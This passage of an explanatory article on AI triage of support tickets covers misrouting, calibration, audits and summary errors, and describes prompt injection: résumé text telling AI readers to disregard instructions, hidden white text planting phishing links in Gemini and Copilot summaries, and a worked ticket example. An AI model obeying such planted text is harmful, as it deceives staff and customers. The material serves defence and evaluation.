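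On a real team, tickets that arrive at night may also wait until morning, which makes even the 49 minutes too optimistic. But a manager can borrow staff from another team, and support agents can dismiss obvious fakes quickly. If a fake takes a tenth of the usual time, 20 of them add only as much work as two ordinary tickets. To cause long delays, the attacker has to write fakes that take effort to check.

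The urgent team would probably notice the flood. If tickets arrive at random, the daily number flagged typically varies by about eight in either direction, so 20 more would soon stand out. The team would find it harder to tell which tickets are false, and it has to keep opening flagged tickets because nine of them each day are real emergencies.

Canale found a similar limit without a deliberate flood. The study measured the share of attacks each detection system found before it produced ten false alarms a day, on the grounds that analysts' attention is scarcer than computing power. That share halved when the simulated company had ten times as many machines.

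### Customers who exaggerate

Many people who get a higher priority than they should are customers exaggerating a real problem, not attackers. Supportbench's *How to prevent “priority inflation” in customer-submitted tickets* uses "priority inflation" to mean customers marking tickets as urgent when they aren't. If a desk ignores the priority a customer chooses and has a model judge the description instead, customers have a reason to exaggerate in the description.

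Medical triage has the same problem. *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services* reports that some patients in South Africa complained of chest pain, collapse or shortness of breath to get a more urgent colour code. Doctors noticed during the consultation that the complaint didn't match the code, but usually found it easier to treat the patient than to argue. A support agent who receives an exaggerated ticket may make the same choice if solving the problem takes less time than sending the customer back to the queue.

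People in real distress can also look like attackers. Archer, Kessler and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 practitioners and 21 patients in UK general practice for *The use of online consultation tools for common mental health conditions*. Many practitioners said some patients sent repeated online requests, especially those who had severe anxiety or were struggling with their mental health. At a support desk, this could look like a small flooding attack, and a strict limit on tickets per sender could block the customers who most need help.

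Exaggeration and malicious injection can produce the same wrong label in different ways. An exaggerated complaint describes the customer's problem and could mislead a human sorter just as well. An attacker who injects text tries to control the sorting itself, with a false staff note or an order to the model, and this often works only if people don't see the text. Some cases are borderline, such as a customer who falsely claims that a staff member promised them priority. A support desk can treat hidden text and forged staff notes as security incidents, but it would be unfair to treat every exaggerated complaint that way.

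### Job applicants who write for the model

There appears to be no published case of someone using injected text to change a support ticket's priority. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a label changed this way looks like an ordinary sorting mistake, and a support agent who corrects it has little reason to look for the cause. The closest documented case comes from recruitment.

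*Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, by Akdemir and Levy, presents 13 snippets from real résumés on Indeed, the job site where both work. Most tell any AI reader to disregard its instructions and call the applicant an excellent candidate. One asks it to pass the applicant on to the next step. In every case Akdemir and Levy identified, the applicant had hidden the text from human recruiters in tiny white type. They do not estimate how common this is.

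They then tested such text on models that rated, from 0 (no evidence) to 4, how well a résumé met each of an employer's criteria. The job site Indeed uses ratings like these to summarize and explain how well a candidate matches a job, so the model assesses applicants but doesn't hire them. The researchers wrote ten injections and tried each one on five OpenAI models, with twelve prompt designs and two answer formats, which made 1,200 experiments. Each experiment covered the same 50 job-applicant pairs, with 485 criteria to rate. An injection succeeded if it reduced the share of zeros by a statistically significant amount.

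| Model | Success rate, all prompt designs | With the weakest design | With the best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.8% | 10% | 0% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9.6% | 40% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 60% | 0% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 48.7% | 90% | 20% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 52.1% | 100% | 0% |

These percentages are shares of experiments, not of résumés. An injection that improved only a few of the 485 ratings counted as a failure, although it may have helped those applicants. A rate of 0 percent therefore doesn't mean that the model rated every résumé fairly. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

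The best prompt design overall put tags around the résumé and told the model, immediately before and after it, that this candidate was trying to manipulate the evaluation. Injections succeeded in only 4 percent of experiments with this design, compared with 34 to 54 percent when the prompt had neither tags nor warnings. Warnings helped much less in the *LongPIBench* tests on a small Llama model. A support desk could try the same wording, but it would be telling the model that every honest customer is trying to manipulate it. Akdemir and Levy had not yet tested how their defences affect the overall quality of the ratings, and o4-mini sometimes refused to answer when the prompt included this warning.

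The most successful injection was a claim that the company's chief executive had already chosen the candidate. It worked in 46.7 percent of experiments, while a plain order to ignore all instructions worked in 16.7 percent. Most of the real applicants had written something close to the plain order, one of the weaker methods.

Akdemir and Levy prefer to make such text ineffective rather than punish the people who send it. Some applicants may be desperate for a job, and others may have used a tool that added the text without their permission. A support desk has a similar reason to be cautious about punishing customers, since someone who forwards a phishing email may send an injection without knowing it.

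## Misrouting when nobody is attacking

A triage model also misroutes tickets from honest customers, by sending them to the wrong team or giving them the wrong priority. Filters for injected text can't reduce these mistakes because the tickets contain no injected text, so a support desk has to find them in other ways. The most expensive mistakes are the hardest to find.

### Why honest tickets go astray

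One cause of misrouting is that teams' jobs overlap. *From POC to production* (Tuggener, Spalinger and Stadelmann, 2026) describes classifiers trained on about 12,000 support requests from business customers in banking, each labelled with one of 78 responsible teams. The best single classifier ranked the right team first for 78.1 percent of test tickets and among its top three for 89.8 percent, so the right team was its second or third choice in more than half of its mistakes. Overlapping teams would produce this pattern, though vague tickets could too. If a desk used this classifier to show support agents three suggestions, as Salesforce does at its lowest setting, the right team would be among them about nine times in ten.

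Misrouting is harder to detect in rare categories. The busiest of the 78 teams had more than 1,400 tickets, while about half had fewer than 100. The researchers held out a fifth of the data for testing, leaving fewer than 20 test tickets for a typical small team. A classifier could misroute them all and its overall accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point. An LLM can work from a written description of a team, so it depends less on past examples, but the desk still has few tickets to test it on.

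Some tickets have no single right answer. The "Can't log in" ticket was about both a password and a probable theft, and a single label would leave out one or the other. Records of past tickets usually show only which team ended up with the case, and even that can be misleading. Zhao and colleagues point out that the person listed as fixing a bug may only have submitted the change for a colleague who lacked access rights. A model trained on such records also learns their mistakes, and the desk then grades the model against the same records.

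Jargon can be a strong clue to where a ticket belongs, but a model may fail to use it. In ISO 20022, an international standard for payment messages, "pain" is short for payment initiation. Tuggener and colleagues found that a simple search for the word picked out the payment team's tickets almost perfectly, but a tuned language model correctly sorted only 88 percent of the tickets containing it. Names a company invents for its own products are harder still, because they appear in no public text and customers use them in different ways.

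They also used an LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, to remove greetings, signatures and quoted messages from the tickets before classification, and told it to keep product names and error codes unchanged. The accuracy of their best single classifier fell from 78.1 to 75.2 percent, so the LLM had evidently removed something useful. When the classifier received both the original and the tidied text, its accuracy rose to 79 percent. A desk that routes tickets from a summary alone may lose information in the same way.

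Customers also leave out the name of the product. Liu and colleagues, who built ByteDance's TickIt, give the example of a customer who reports errors on multiple "instances". If these are GPU servers, the fault may be critical. If they are scheduled data-processing jobs, the errors often mean only that a few automatic retries failed. TickIt therefore uses its model to identify the product as well as the problem.

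Records from Microsoft suggest that incidents are easier to route when the report names the failing product. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. When monitoring software raised the incident, it reached the right team at the first attempt 90.7 percent of the time. When a person reported it, 14.3 percent of incidents later moved to another team. The researchers partly credit the titles of the monitor-raised incidents, which name the failing service. They did not test an LLM as a router, and the incidents people report may also be more difficult.

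Wording matters even when the customer includes every relevant fact. *The LLM-Augmented Clustering for Customer Support Ticket Triage* (Sagar, 2026) describes ticket text as short and noisy, with very different words for the same issue. Someone writing in a second language may not know the usual term for a fault, or may describe an emergency in the polite, flat phrases they learned at school. The model could then rank the ticket too low, much as it overlooks the bland reports that TickIt's developers describe.

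Finally, the correct label for a ticket can change when a company launches a product, merges two teams or moves a task from one team to another. Zhao and colleagues list such changes, along with new teams that have no history, among the main practical obstacles to automated triage. With an LLM, someone can update the list of teams by editing the prompt, but only if they are told about the reorganisation.

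### How often routers choose the right team

Tuggener and colleagues compared several kinds of classifier on the bank tickets. Two were encoders, language models that turn text into numbers for sorting instead of writing an answer. A much simpler classifier counted sequences of three to five characters and gave more weight to unusual ones. They also tested an ensemble in which the simple classifier proposed five teams, a second classifier added three, and a ranking model chose among them.

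| Classifier | Accuracy | Training time | Accuracy on later tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker encoder | 71.6% | About 12 hours | Not reported |
| Better encoder | 75.9% | About 12 hours | Not reported |
| Character patterns | 78.1% | 17 seconds | 75% |
| Ensemble | 79.6% | Minutes | 78.0% |

The roughly 2,000 later tickets came from a six-month period after the original data. The ensemble's drop of 1.6 points is small enough that it could be due to chance. The simple classifier lost about twice as much, but a support desk can retrain it in seconds. The encoders did badly in trials before launch because they were overconfident and sensitive to changes in the tickets, though the paper gives no figures for this. The paper covers only one organisation, and the six months would be an easier test if they included no major reorganisation.

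None of these classifiers was a chatbot-style LLM, since GPT-4.1-mini only cleaned the text. *TeleDoCTR*, from Nokia Bell Labs, tested a generative model as the router. The researchers further trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on about 192,000 telecommunications fault tickets. It then chose the correct label, out of 11, for 80.31 percent of 59,904 other tickets. The best encoder, which they had adapted to telecoms vocabulary, reached 79.60 percent.

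That difference is about 425 more correct tickets out of nearly 60,000. The researchers attribute it to the larger model's ability to handle more complexity and longer tickets, up to 10,000 tokens. Accuracy also differed between teams, and the researchers describe one team as among the hardest to predict. All the tickets were technical reports with product fields and selected log lines, so a model that reads ordinary customer emails could do better or worse. The two studies' similar accuracies are a coincidence, because choosing among 78 teams is harder than choosing among 11.

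Routing accuracy counts every ticket equally, so precision and recall are more useful measures for urgent tickets. Precision is the share of flagged tickets that are really urgent, and recall is the share of urgent tickets that the model flags. At the example desk, precision is about 15 percent and recall is 90 percent.

Liu and colleagues report results for TickIt, which flags tickets that need special attention. Between August and December 2024, it processed 20,066 tickets and escalated 2,012 of them. Staff voted on 472 of these escalations and approved about 81 percent of those 472. In a test on 160 tickets, the best version of the model had a precision of 81.8 percent and a recall of 91.2 percent.

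TickIt's recall of more than 90 percent doesn't measure how many serious tickets it fails to escalate, because all 160 test tickets came from those it had already escalated and staff had voted on. The paper doesn't report how many of the 18,054 tickets that TickIt didn't escalate were serious. If staff would have approved 81 percent of all the escalations, or about 1,630, and 1 percent of the other tickets were serious, the real recall would be about 90 percent. If 5 percent were serious, it would be about 64 percent.

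A model with high precision can also have poor recall. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smaller models in the same test, had the highest precision, 91.6 percent, because it rarely escalated anything. It missed almost two-thirds of the tickets that should have been escalated.

### When a confidence score can be trusted

A confidence threshold is a poor defence against injected text, but it can separate easy honest tickets from difficult ones that a person should sort. How well this works depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

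The Brier score measures the whole set of probabilities. For each ticket, it takes the difference between the probability the model gave each team and the truth, which is 1 for the right team and 0 for all others. It squares these differences, adds them up, and averages the result over all *N* tickets:

BS = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Σₖ (*p*ᵢₖ − *y*ᵢₖ)².

Here *p*ᵢₖ is the model's probability that ticket *i* belongs to team *k*, and *y*ᵢₖ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0. In the earlier example, the model gave "password reset" a probability of 0.85, "account security" 0.12, and everything else 0.03. If "password reset" is right, the ticket scores about 0.04. If "account security" is right, it scores about 1.50, because confident mistakes raise the Brier score sharply.

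The expected calibration error (ECE) looks only at the confidence in the chosen label. It groups tickets with similar confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here is an invented example with 1,000 tickets:

| Average confidence | Tickets | Model is right | Mistakes expected | Actual mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
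| 0.95 | 700 | 93% | 35 | 49 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 65% | 60 | 70 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 50% | 60 | 50 |

The gaps are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.034.

Tuggener and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.128 and an ECE of 0.036 for their ensemble. The simple classifier alone was almost as accurate, but its ECE was 0.34, so its confidence scores were unreliable. The ensemble's Brier score doesn't quite fit the formula above, which the paper also gives. By that formula, a perfectly calibrated model with 79.6 percent accuracy can't score below 0.204. The reported 0.128 probably covers only the confidence in the chosen team.

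A desk needs both measures, because a low ECE doesn't guarantee that a confidence threshold will be useful. A model that gave every ticket a confidence of 0.796 and was right 79.6 percent of the time would have an ECE of zero, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Its Brier score for the chosen team would be 0.162. If the ensemble's 0.128 is also a Brier score for the chosen team, its confidence scores distinguish easy tickets from hard ones.

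Before turning on automatic routing, a desk can use figures like these to estimate roughly how many mistakes a threshold will let through. If the desk in the invented example automatically routes only the 700 tickets in the top group, it expects 35 mistakes and gets 49, or 40 percent more, even though the ECE is slightly better than the ensemble's. Accuracy is only two points lower than expected, at 93 percent instead of 95, but two points is large compared with an expected error rate of 5 percent. The average can also hide a much larger gap for a rare team, and the bank study does not report whether the ensemble stayed well calibrated on the later tickets.

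The confidence that an LLM states in words or numbers may be less useful. *READY or Not* (2026) tested AI agents on a task where the possible answers were yes, no, and two kinds of "indeterminate". When the agents answered yes, they succeeded 86 percent of the time, with an average confidence of 0.89. When they called a case medically ambiguous, they succeeded 34 percent of the time, with an average confidence of 0.80. A seemingly cautious confidence threshold of 0.75 would still let through many of the ambiguous cases, most of which were wrong.

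These agents also used few distinct confidence values, which makes a threshold hard to adjust. When the researchers set three increasingly high reliability targets, the share of Claude Opus 5's answers that needed human review was 0.8, 22.4 and 37.9 percent. A desk with 1,000 tickets a day would therefore have to review 8, 224 or 379 of them, with no setting in between. At the two higher targets, all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers needed human review.

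Two studies of models that judge other models' answers show that a confidence threshold can raise accuracy but fails easily. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026), a judging model called Jev passed its least confident answers, about 10 percent, to a second model. Accuracy rose from 89.57 to 92.73 percent on one task, but by less than one percentage point on two others. Choosing answers by confidence always worked better than passing on the same number at random.

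*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that a threshold chosen on one set of examples might not suit another. On one benchmark, the researchers set the threshold using only 78 items, which happened to be easier than the rest. The model then handed over 16 percent of the cases, and accuracy fell 17 points short of the goal. With thresholds borrowed from other benchmarks, it handed over between 33 and 100 percent. The paper concludes that setting a threshold takes a few hundred labelled items of the kind the model will receive. A support desk would therefore need to label its own recent tickets, and to check the threshold again after a product launch or a change of model.

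### Why accuracy hides the expensive mistake

At the example desk, a model that never flagged anything would have the higher accuracy, because every mistake lowers accuracy by the same amount, however serious it is. Zhao and colleagues describe the same weakness in common training methods, which don't distinguish between kinds of misclassification.

A cost matrix corrects this by weighting each kind of result separately. In the matrix below, a ticket that the urgent team opens and finds to be ordinary has a weight of 1. The weight of 100 for a missed urgent ticket is invented, and a real desk would have to choose its own.

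| | Model flags the ticket | Model does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket is urgent | 0 | 100 |
| Ticket is ordinary | 1 | 0 |

If a false flag counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 100, the example model's 49.5 false flags and one miss on an average day total 149.5 units. The model that never flags anything misses all ten urgent tickets, for a total of 1,000. The exact weight given to a miss hardly affects this comparison, because the example model does better whenever a miss is more than 5.5 times as harmful as a false flag.

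The matrix also shows when to flag a ticket. Let *p* be the probability that it is urgent, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false flag. Flagging is worthwhile when the expected cost of leaving the ticket alone, *pM*, is greater than the expected cost of a false flag, (1 − *p*)*F*. This happens when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

At the costs given above, the desk should flag any ticket with more than about a 1 percent chance of being urgent. Even if missing an urgent ticket cost only ten times as much as a false flag, the threshold would be about 9 percent.

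This differs from an ordinary confidence threshold, which uses only the probability of the most likely label. The model gave "password reset" a probability of 85 percent for the "Can't log in" ticket, so a threshold of 0.80 would send it to the accounts queue without human review. But the model also gave "account security" a probability of 12 percent. If that label means the ticket is urgent, the desk should flag it at either price. The calculation also depends on calibration, meaning that roughly 12 of every 100 tickets given a 12 percent probability of "account security" should belong under that label.

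The desk can't flag everything above 1 percent, because 1 percent is also the average share of urgent tickets and the urgent team can handle only 80 a day. False flags also add more delay as the team gets busier. By the one-worker queueing formula from the previous section, the average wait is 49 minutes with 58.5 flags a day but 4.5 hours with 75. Lowering the limit could therefore catch an extra urgent ticket but delay all the others.

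A quick human check avoids some of this trade-off. The desk can have one person read the doubtful tickets and pass only the serious ones to the urgent team. Liu and colleagues estimate that a person needs about a minute to read all the messages in a ticket and decide whether to escalate it. At that speed, checking 100 doubtful tickets a day would take less than two hours. The check only helps with tickets the model scores as uncertain. If the model gives a real emergency a 0.1 percent chance of being urgent, the ticket still goes to the ordinary queue without a check.

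### How long a miss stays hidden

Someone on the urgent team will notice a false flag as soon as they open the ticket. A missed urgent ticket, however, waits among about 940 others that the model did not flag. A support agent may recognise it when its turn comes, but by then it has been delayed, and the agent may solve the problem without reporting the wrong label.

The desk could check for misses by having someone read 50 random unflagged tickets every day. With one urgent ticket among 941.5, the chance of finding it that day is

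50/941.5 ≈ 0.053,

or about 5 percent. If the model misses one urgent ticket every day, the first discovery takes 1/0.053 ≈ 19 days on average. By then the model has missed about 19 urgent tickets, and the audit has found one of them.

The wait could easily be longer, since there is a 19 percent chance that the audit finds nothing in 30 days. The desk would need 55 days for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one miss. A manager who sees a month of clean audits may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model catches everything. If the desk reads 1,000 tickets over 20 days and none is urgent, a 95 percent confidence limit still allows for up to about 2.8 misses a day.

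The audit is also slow to show that the model is getting worse. If a new product caused the model to miss three urgent tickets a day instead of one, the audit would find an average of about 4.8 misses in 30 days, up from 1.6. But in about three out of ten such months, it would find three or fewer, which could easily happen in a normal month.

Reading more tickets helps, but someone would have to read about 471 of them to have an even chance of finding the day's miss. At a minute each, that would take nearly eight hours, and the desk would be paying a person to repeat about half of the model's work.

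Choosing which tickets to check may work better than checking more of them. If half the misses were among the 50 unflagged tickets with the highest estimated chance of being urgent, checking those 50 would find one every two days on average. It is uncertain whether the estimates are good enough for this. In *READY or Not*, a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one of the same kind only 61 to 67 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The desk should also audit some tickets at random, because only a random sample can show how many urgent tickets the model misses with full confidence.

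The desk can also keep a collection of past tickets that turned out to be urgent and rerun them through the model each week. With 50 tickets, a model that catches 90 percent would miss about five, and one that had fallen to 70 percent would miss about 15, a difference the desk would notice in one run. Old tickets don't mention new products or use new customers' vocabulary, so someone has to keep adding recent ones. The collection also leaves out any emergencies that nobody recognised.

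### What transfers, reopened tickets and complaints overlook

Most ticket systems already record events that may point to a misrouted ticket, but each of these events depends on somebody noticing the problem and acting on it.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to another team | A wrong queue | An urgent ticket waiting in the right queue with the wrong priority |
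| Priority raised by a support agent | A missed urgent ticket | The hours before the agent opened it, and agents who fix the problem without changing the field |
| Reopened ticket | An answer that did not solve the problem | Customers who give up or open a new ticket instead |
| Complaint | Harm that a customer has noticed | Harm the customer doesn't know about, and people who rarely complain |
| Vote on an urgent flag | A false flag | Every ticket the model did not flag |

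A transfer isn't always a mistake, so the transfer rate, for which Anthropic's guide sets a target, is an imperfect measure of routing quality. Chen and colleagues note that some incidents move because several teams have to work on them, so Microsoft's 14.3 percent includes some that started in the right place. A desk can distinguish these from misrouted tickets by asking whoever transfers a ticket to choose a reason, such as "wrong team" or "next step".

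A low transfer rate can also hide misrouted tickets. A billing agent who receives a technical question may look up the answer instead of transferring the ticket, which helps the customer but makes the routing look correct. Agents are more likely to do this when managers reward teams for few transfers. If the desk later trains its model on those tickets, the model will learn to send more technical questions to billing.

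Reopened tickets and complaints arrive later still, and they over-represent customers who are confident, persistent and able to write to the desk again. A customer whose recovery address a thief has changed may no longer receive the desk's emails. The records might then show the case as a ticket that a support agent closed because the customer didn't reply.

None of these signals can replace the audit, but the desk can use a sudden change in one of them to decide where to look. If transfers out of the billing queue double in the week after a product launch, an auditor can read that week's billing tickets instead of a random sample from all queues.

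### Unequal errors between customers

A model that catches 90 percent of urgent tickets overall may catch a much smaller share from some customers. Suppose one of the example desk's ten daily urgent tickets comes from someone writing in a second language. If the model catches 60 percent of those and about 93 percent of the others, it still catches 90 percent overall. Second-language customers are then about six times as likely to have an urgent ticket missed, but the desk can't see this from its overall catch rate.

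No published study appears to compare ticket-routing errors between languages or customer groups. The bank study doesn't allow this comparison, because its cleaning prompt assumed that the tickets were in German and its accuracy figures cover all customers together. A desk therefore has reason to measure the difference itself, since the ordinary causes of misrouting put some groups at a clear disadvantage. Small customers may use a rarely sold product, new customers don't know the company's jargon, and people writing in a second language may not use the words the model associates with danger.

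A confidence threshold could reduce the difference or leave it hidden. If the model is less confident about second-language tickets, more of them go to a person, who may sort them correctly after a short delay. If it is wrong about them but just as confident, they pass the threshold like other tickets. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), a study of small models that pass difficult questions to larger ones, uses a method that a support desk could borrow. It measures accuracy separately for English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, and divides the examples into five groups by confidence to see whether mistakes occur mainly where confidence is low.

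The random audit checks far too few tickets for such a comparison. In the example, the model would miss about 12 urgent second-language tickets in 30 days, and the daily check of 50 tickets would probably find one or none of them. Fifty past urgent tickets from each group would be enough to show a gap as large as 60 versus 93 percent. But if support agents overlooked the same flatly worded emergencies in the past, those tickets would be missing from the collection too.

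The desk can partly avoid that problem by testing the model on the same emergency described in different words. The desk can take an urgent ticket that the model sorts correctly and have several people, including speakers of the customers' other languages, rewrite it without changing the facts. If the model gives any version a lower priority, the desk has found an unequal error without waiting for it to harm a customer.

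## Errors and planted text in summaries and draft replies

A summary can contain any statement about the customer, any instruction to the support agent and any link, whereas a label can only come from the desk's own list. An agent who opens a mislabeled ticket still reads the customer's own words, but an agent given a summary may read it instead of the ticket.

Support desks use summaries partly so that staff can read less. At Airbnb, a language model writes short notes on each support case during the conversation. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2025) reports that this cut handling time by 3 percent compared with sites that got one summary at the end, and by up to 9 percent on the most complex cases. The paper attributes part of the saving to support agents reading less of the raw conversation. Agents would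 lose that part of the saving if they checked every note, but without any checks they depend on the notes being right.

### One ticket and four faulty summaries

Here is a longer version of the "Can't log in" ticket. This time the customer forwards two emails instead of attaching a screenshot.

> **Subject:** Can't log in
>
> Hi, I haven't been able to get into my account since this morning. I've typed my password about ten times and it just says it's wrong. I cleared my cookies, tried on my phone and restarted everything. I need the invoices in there by Friday. I did the identity check with your colleague on the phone yesterday, so please don't make me go through it again. I also got an email last night about a new recovery address, and I never set one. It's below, with another one that came right after it.
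>
> **Forwarded email 1:** The recovery address for your account changed at 02:14.
>
> **Forwarded email 2:** We have noticed unusual activity and are looking into it.
>
> *[Under the second email, in white type on a white background, is a passage meant for AI tools. It tells them to end any summary with a security notice and a link.]*

The customer sent the first email, and the thief sent the second. A sound summary would be: "Customer can't log in and did not make last night's change to the recovery address. Customer reports passing an identity check by phone, but the ticket has no record of it."

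| Failure | Faulty summary |
|---|---|
| Omitted fact | Customer's password has stopped working. Usual fixes tried. Needs invoices by Friday. |
| Invented detail | Customer can't log in after switching to a new phone. Recovery address changed last night. |
| Claim restated as fact | Customer can't log in and wants last night's change of recovery address undone. Identity verified by phone. |
| Planted text | Customer can't log in and reports an unknown recovery address. SECURITY NOTICE: sign in again before opening this account. [link] |

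If the summary omits the changed recovery address, the support agent may send a reset link to the address on file, which now belongs to the thief. The invented phone may lead to a similar mistake by giving the agent an innocent explanation for the changed address.

"Identity verified" is dangerous in a summary even though the model can't change the account. Suppose the company lets agents change a recovery address only after an identity check. The model can't make the change or perform the check, but its summary presents the check as done. The customer in our example is probably honest, but an impostor could write the same sentence, and the agent's only evidence of identity would then be the impostor's own claim, reworded in the company's style.

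A phishing email usually reaches staff with an unfamiliar sender's address and perhaps a warning banner, but the planted notice appears in a summary inside the help-desk software, with neither. If the link leads to a copy of the staff sign-in page, an agent who enters a password there can give the attacker access to every customer record the agent can open, even though the model has only written text.

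### How often summaries leave things out or make them up

In *Spot the BlindSpots*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025) had 20 language models summarise 2,500 real calls to contact centres. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the content of each call and summary into categories, then measured coverage, the share of a call's categories that also appear in its summary. If a call includes a case number, a product name and a callback number, but the summary has only the product name, coverage of these details is one third.

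Average coverage was 80.7 percent across all measured aspects, but only 53.7 percent for types of named detail. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on named details, at 71 percent. Coverage of urgency was 92.5 percent, but this figure averages over all the urgency labels in a call and doesn't show how often a summary dropped the urgent one. Coverage also counts categories, not facts, so a summary with only one of a caller's three phone numbers gets full credit for phone numbers.

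Summaries can score well for overall quality and still leave out important types of detail. Amazon's Nova Pro got 4.85 out of 5 from a model acting as judge, although its summaries covered less than half of the types of named detail.

At Airbnb, human reviewers compared the model's notes with notes that support agents had written. Their ratings appear to be for an earlier version of the system, which wrote its summary at the end of the conversation.

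| Language | Completeness, model | Completeness, agents | Truthfulness, model | Truthfulness, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.884 | 0.683 | 0.917 | 0.801 |
| French | 0.894 | 0.604 | 0.875 | 0.825 |
| Spanish | 0.835 | 0.585 | 0.904 | 0.775 |

The model did better than the agents in every language, so its notes were probably better for handing a case to a colleague. But a triage summary replaces the customer's message, so the fairer comparison is with an agent who reads that message.

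Each score is an average of yes/no answers. Completeness covers three questions, on the customer's issue, the agent's promises and the solution, so a score of 0.884 means that 11.6 percent of the answers were "no". If all three questions applied to every case, between 11.6 and 34.8 percent of summaries would have at least one gap. The share would be lowest if every incomplete summary failed all three questions, and highest if each failed only one. A desk with 1,000 tickets a day would then get between 116 and 348 incomplete summaries daily.

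In a separate test on 1,200 cases, GPT-4o as judge scored a later version of the model 0.996 for truthfulness. That score may be too high, because in an expert audit of 522 cases, the GPT-4o judge appears to have caught about 73 percent of the truthfulness errors, and ordinary human annotators about 46 percent. The guidelines for human reviewers also listed authentication steps among the details a summary may leave out, so a summary could count as complete without saying whether the customer had passed an identity check.

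Models can invent details when a ticket contains very little. *FECT* (2025), a study of contact-centre transcripts, describes a model asked to state why a customer called. The recording held only a voicemail, but the model answered that the customer had called about "the management system". A support ticket with an empty body and an unreadable attachment could lead to a similar guess.

Summaries also often state a speaker's claims as fact, at least in everyday chats. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, summarise 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant. Human annotators found that 20.8 percent of the summaries stated a speaker's claim as fact, and 29.7 percent left out at least one message. The first error was most common at the start of a summary, because people tended to begin by explaining why they needed something and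 the model didn't attribute the explanation to them. Customers often begin tickets the same way. Ramnath and colleagues consider stating claims as fact acceptable when little is at stake, but a problem in a conversation between a client and a bank.

Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, and a short ticket is easier to summarise than a long call. A support desk can measure its own error rate by having people compare a sample of summaries with the tickets, as long as the reviewers count it as an error when a summary leaves out "customer says" and presents the customer's claim as fact.

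### Planted text in the summaries of real assistants

The documented cases come from office assistants, not support desks. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a demonstration on Gemini, the assistant in Google's email and office programs, in which a researcher hid text in an email by making it white or setting its font size to zero. When the recipient clicked the summary button, the hidden text caused Gemini to add a warning that the recipient's password was compromised, with a phone number to call. The warning looked as if it came from Google. The attack needed no link or attachment, and Figueroa notes that it could also be sent through automated ticketing emails.

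Google had seen no real attacks of this kind at the time, according to TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Geminis summary feature* (2025). The demonstration shows that planted text can appear in a summary, but it doesn't measure how often criminals try this.

Permiso, a security company, got a similar result with Microsoft's Copilot when text added to the end of an email produced a believable security alert in the summary. Permiso calls the main danger "trust transfer", meaning people take the assistant's output for a message from the system even when an attacker has shaped it. The effect differed between Outlook's summary button, Outlook's Copilot chat and Copilot in Teams, as TechRepublic's *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* also reports. A support desk should therefore test the exact feature its agents use, since good results with one feature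 may not hold for another.

Microsoft registered a Copilot vulnerability in March 2026. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) links it to manipulated summaries and rates its severity 7.1 out of 10. The official entry, GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), lists no known exploitation and classes the flaw as information disclosure, which the next section covers. In May 2026, Permiso disclosed that text hidden in web pages could appear in ChatGPT's summaries of them, according to eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026). A triage model that opens links in tickets could have the same problem.

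### When a person has to press send

If the model only drafts replies, nothing reaches the customer until a support agent sends it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, the chatbot's replies went straight to the customer. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. The airline's policy did not allow applications after the trip.

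Air Canada refused the refund and argued it was not responsible for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't establish whether the chatbot was a language model, but a language model could easily produce the same answer.

A support agent who knew the bereavement policy would have deleted the sentence from a draft, but one who didn't might have sent the draft, because a false deadline looks just like a true one. Review before sending works best for errors that the agent can spot by comparing the draft with the ticket, such as a wrong name or an unanswered question. To catch a false policy, the agent has to know the rule or look it up, which takes some of the time the draft was meant to save. A support desk can reduce this work by keeping approved passages on refunds, deadlines and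 fees, and having ordinary code insert them into drafts unchanged. The model can still pick the wrong passage, but it can't make up a new rule.

A draft can also seem to confirm a faulty summary. If the summary contains "identity verified", the same model may begin its draft by thanking the customer for completing the check. The agent then sees the claim twice, although both versions come from one unproven sentence in the ticket. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, makes this harder to notice.

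Planted text in a draft may do the most harm to a cautious customer. The customer in our example distrusted the strange emails and forwarded them to the support desk. If the hidden passage puts the thief's link into the draft and the agent sends it, the customer receives that link from the company's real address, in reply to their question.

### Which remedies help with which failure

| Remedy | Omitted fact | Invented detail | Claim restated as fact | Planted text |
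|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted evidence beside each statement | No help | Strong help | Helps if the quote shows who wrote it | Little help |
| Original text in view | Helps if the agent reads it | Helps if the agent reads it | Helps if the agent reads it | Helps if hidden text becomes visible |
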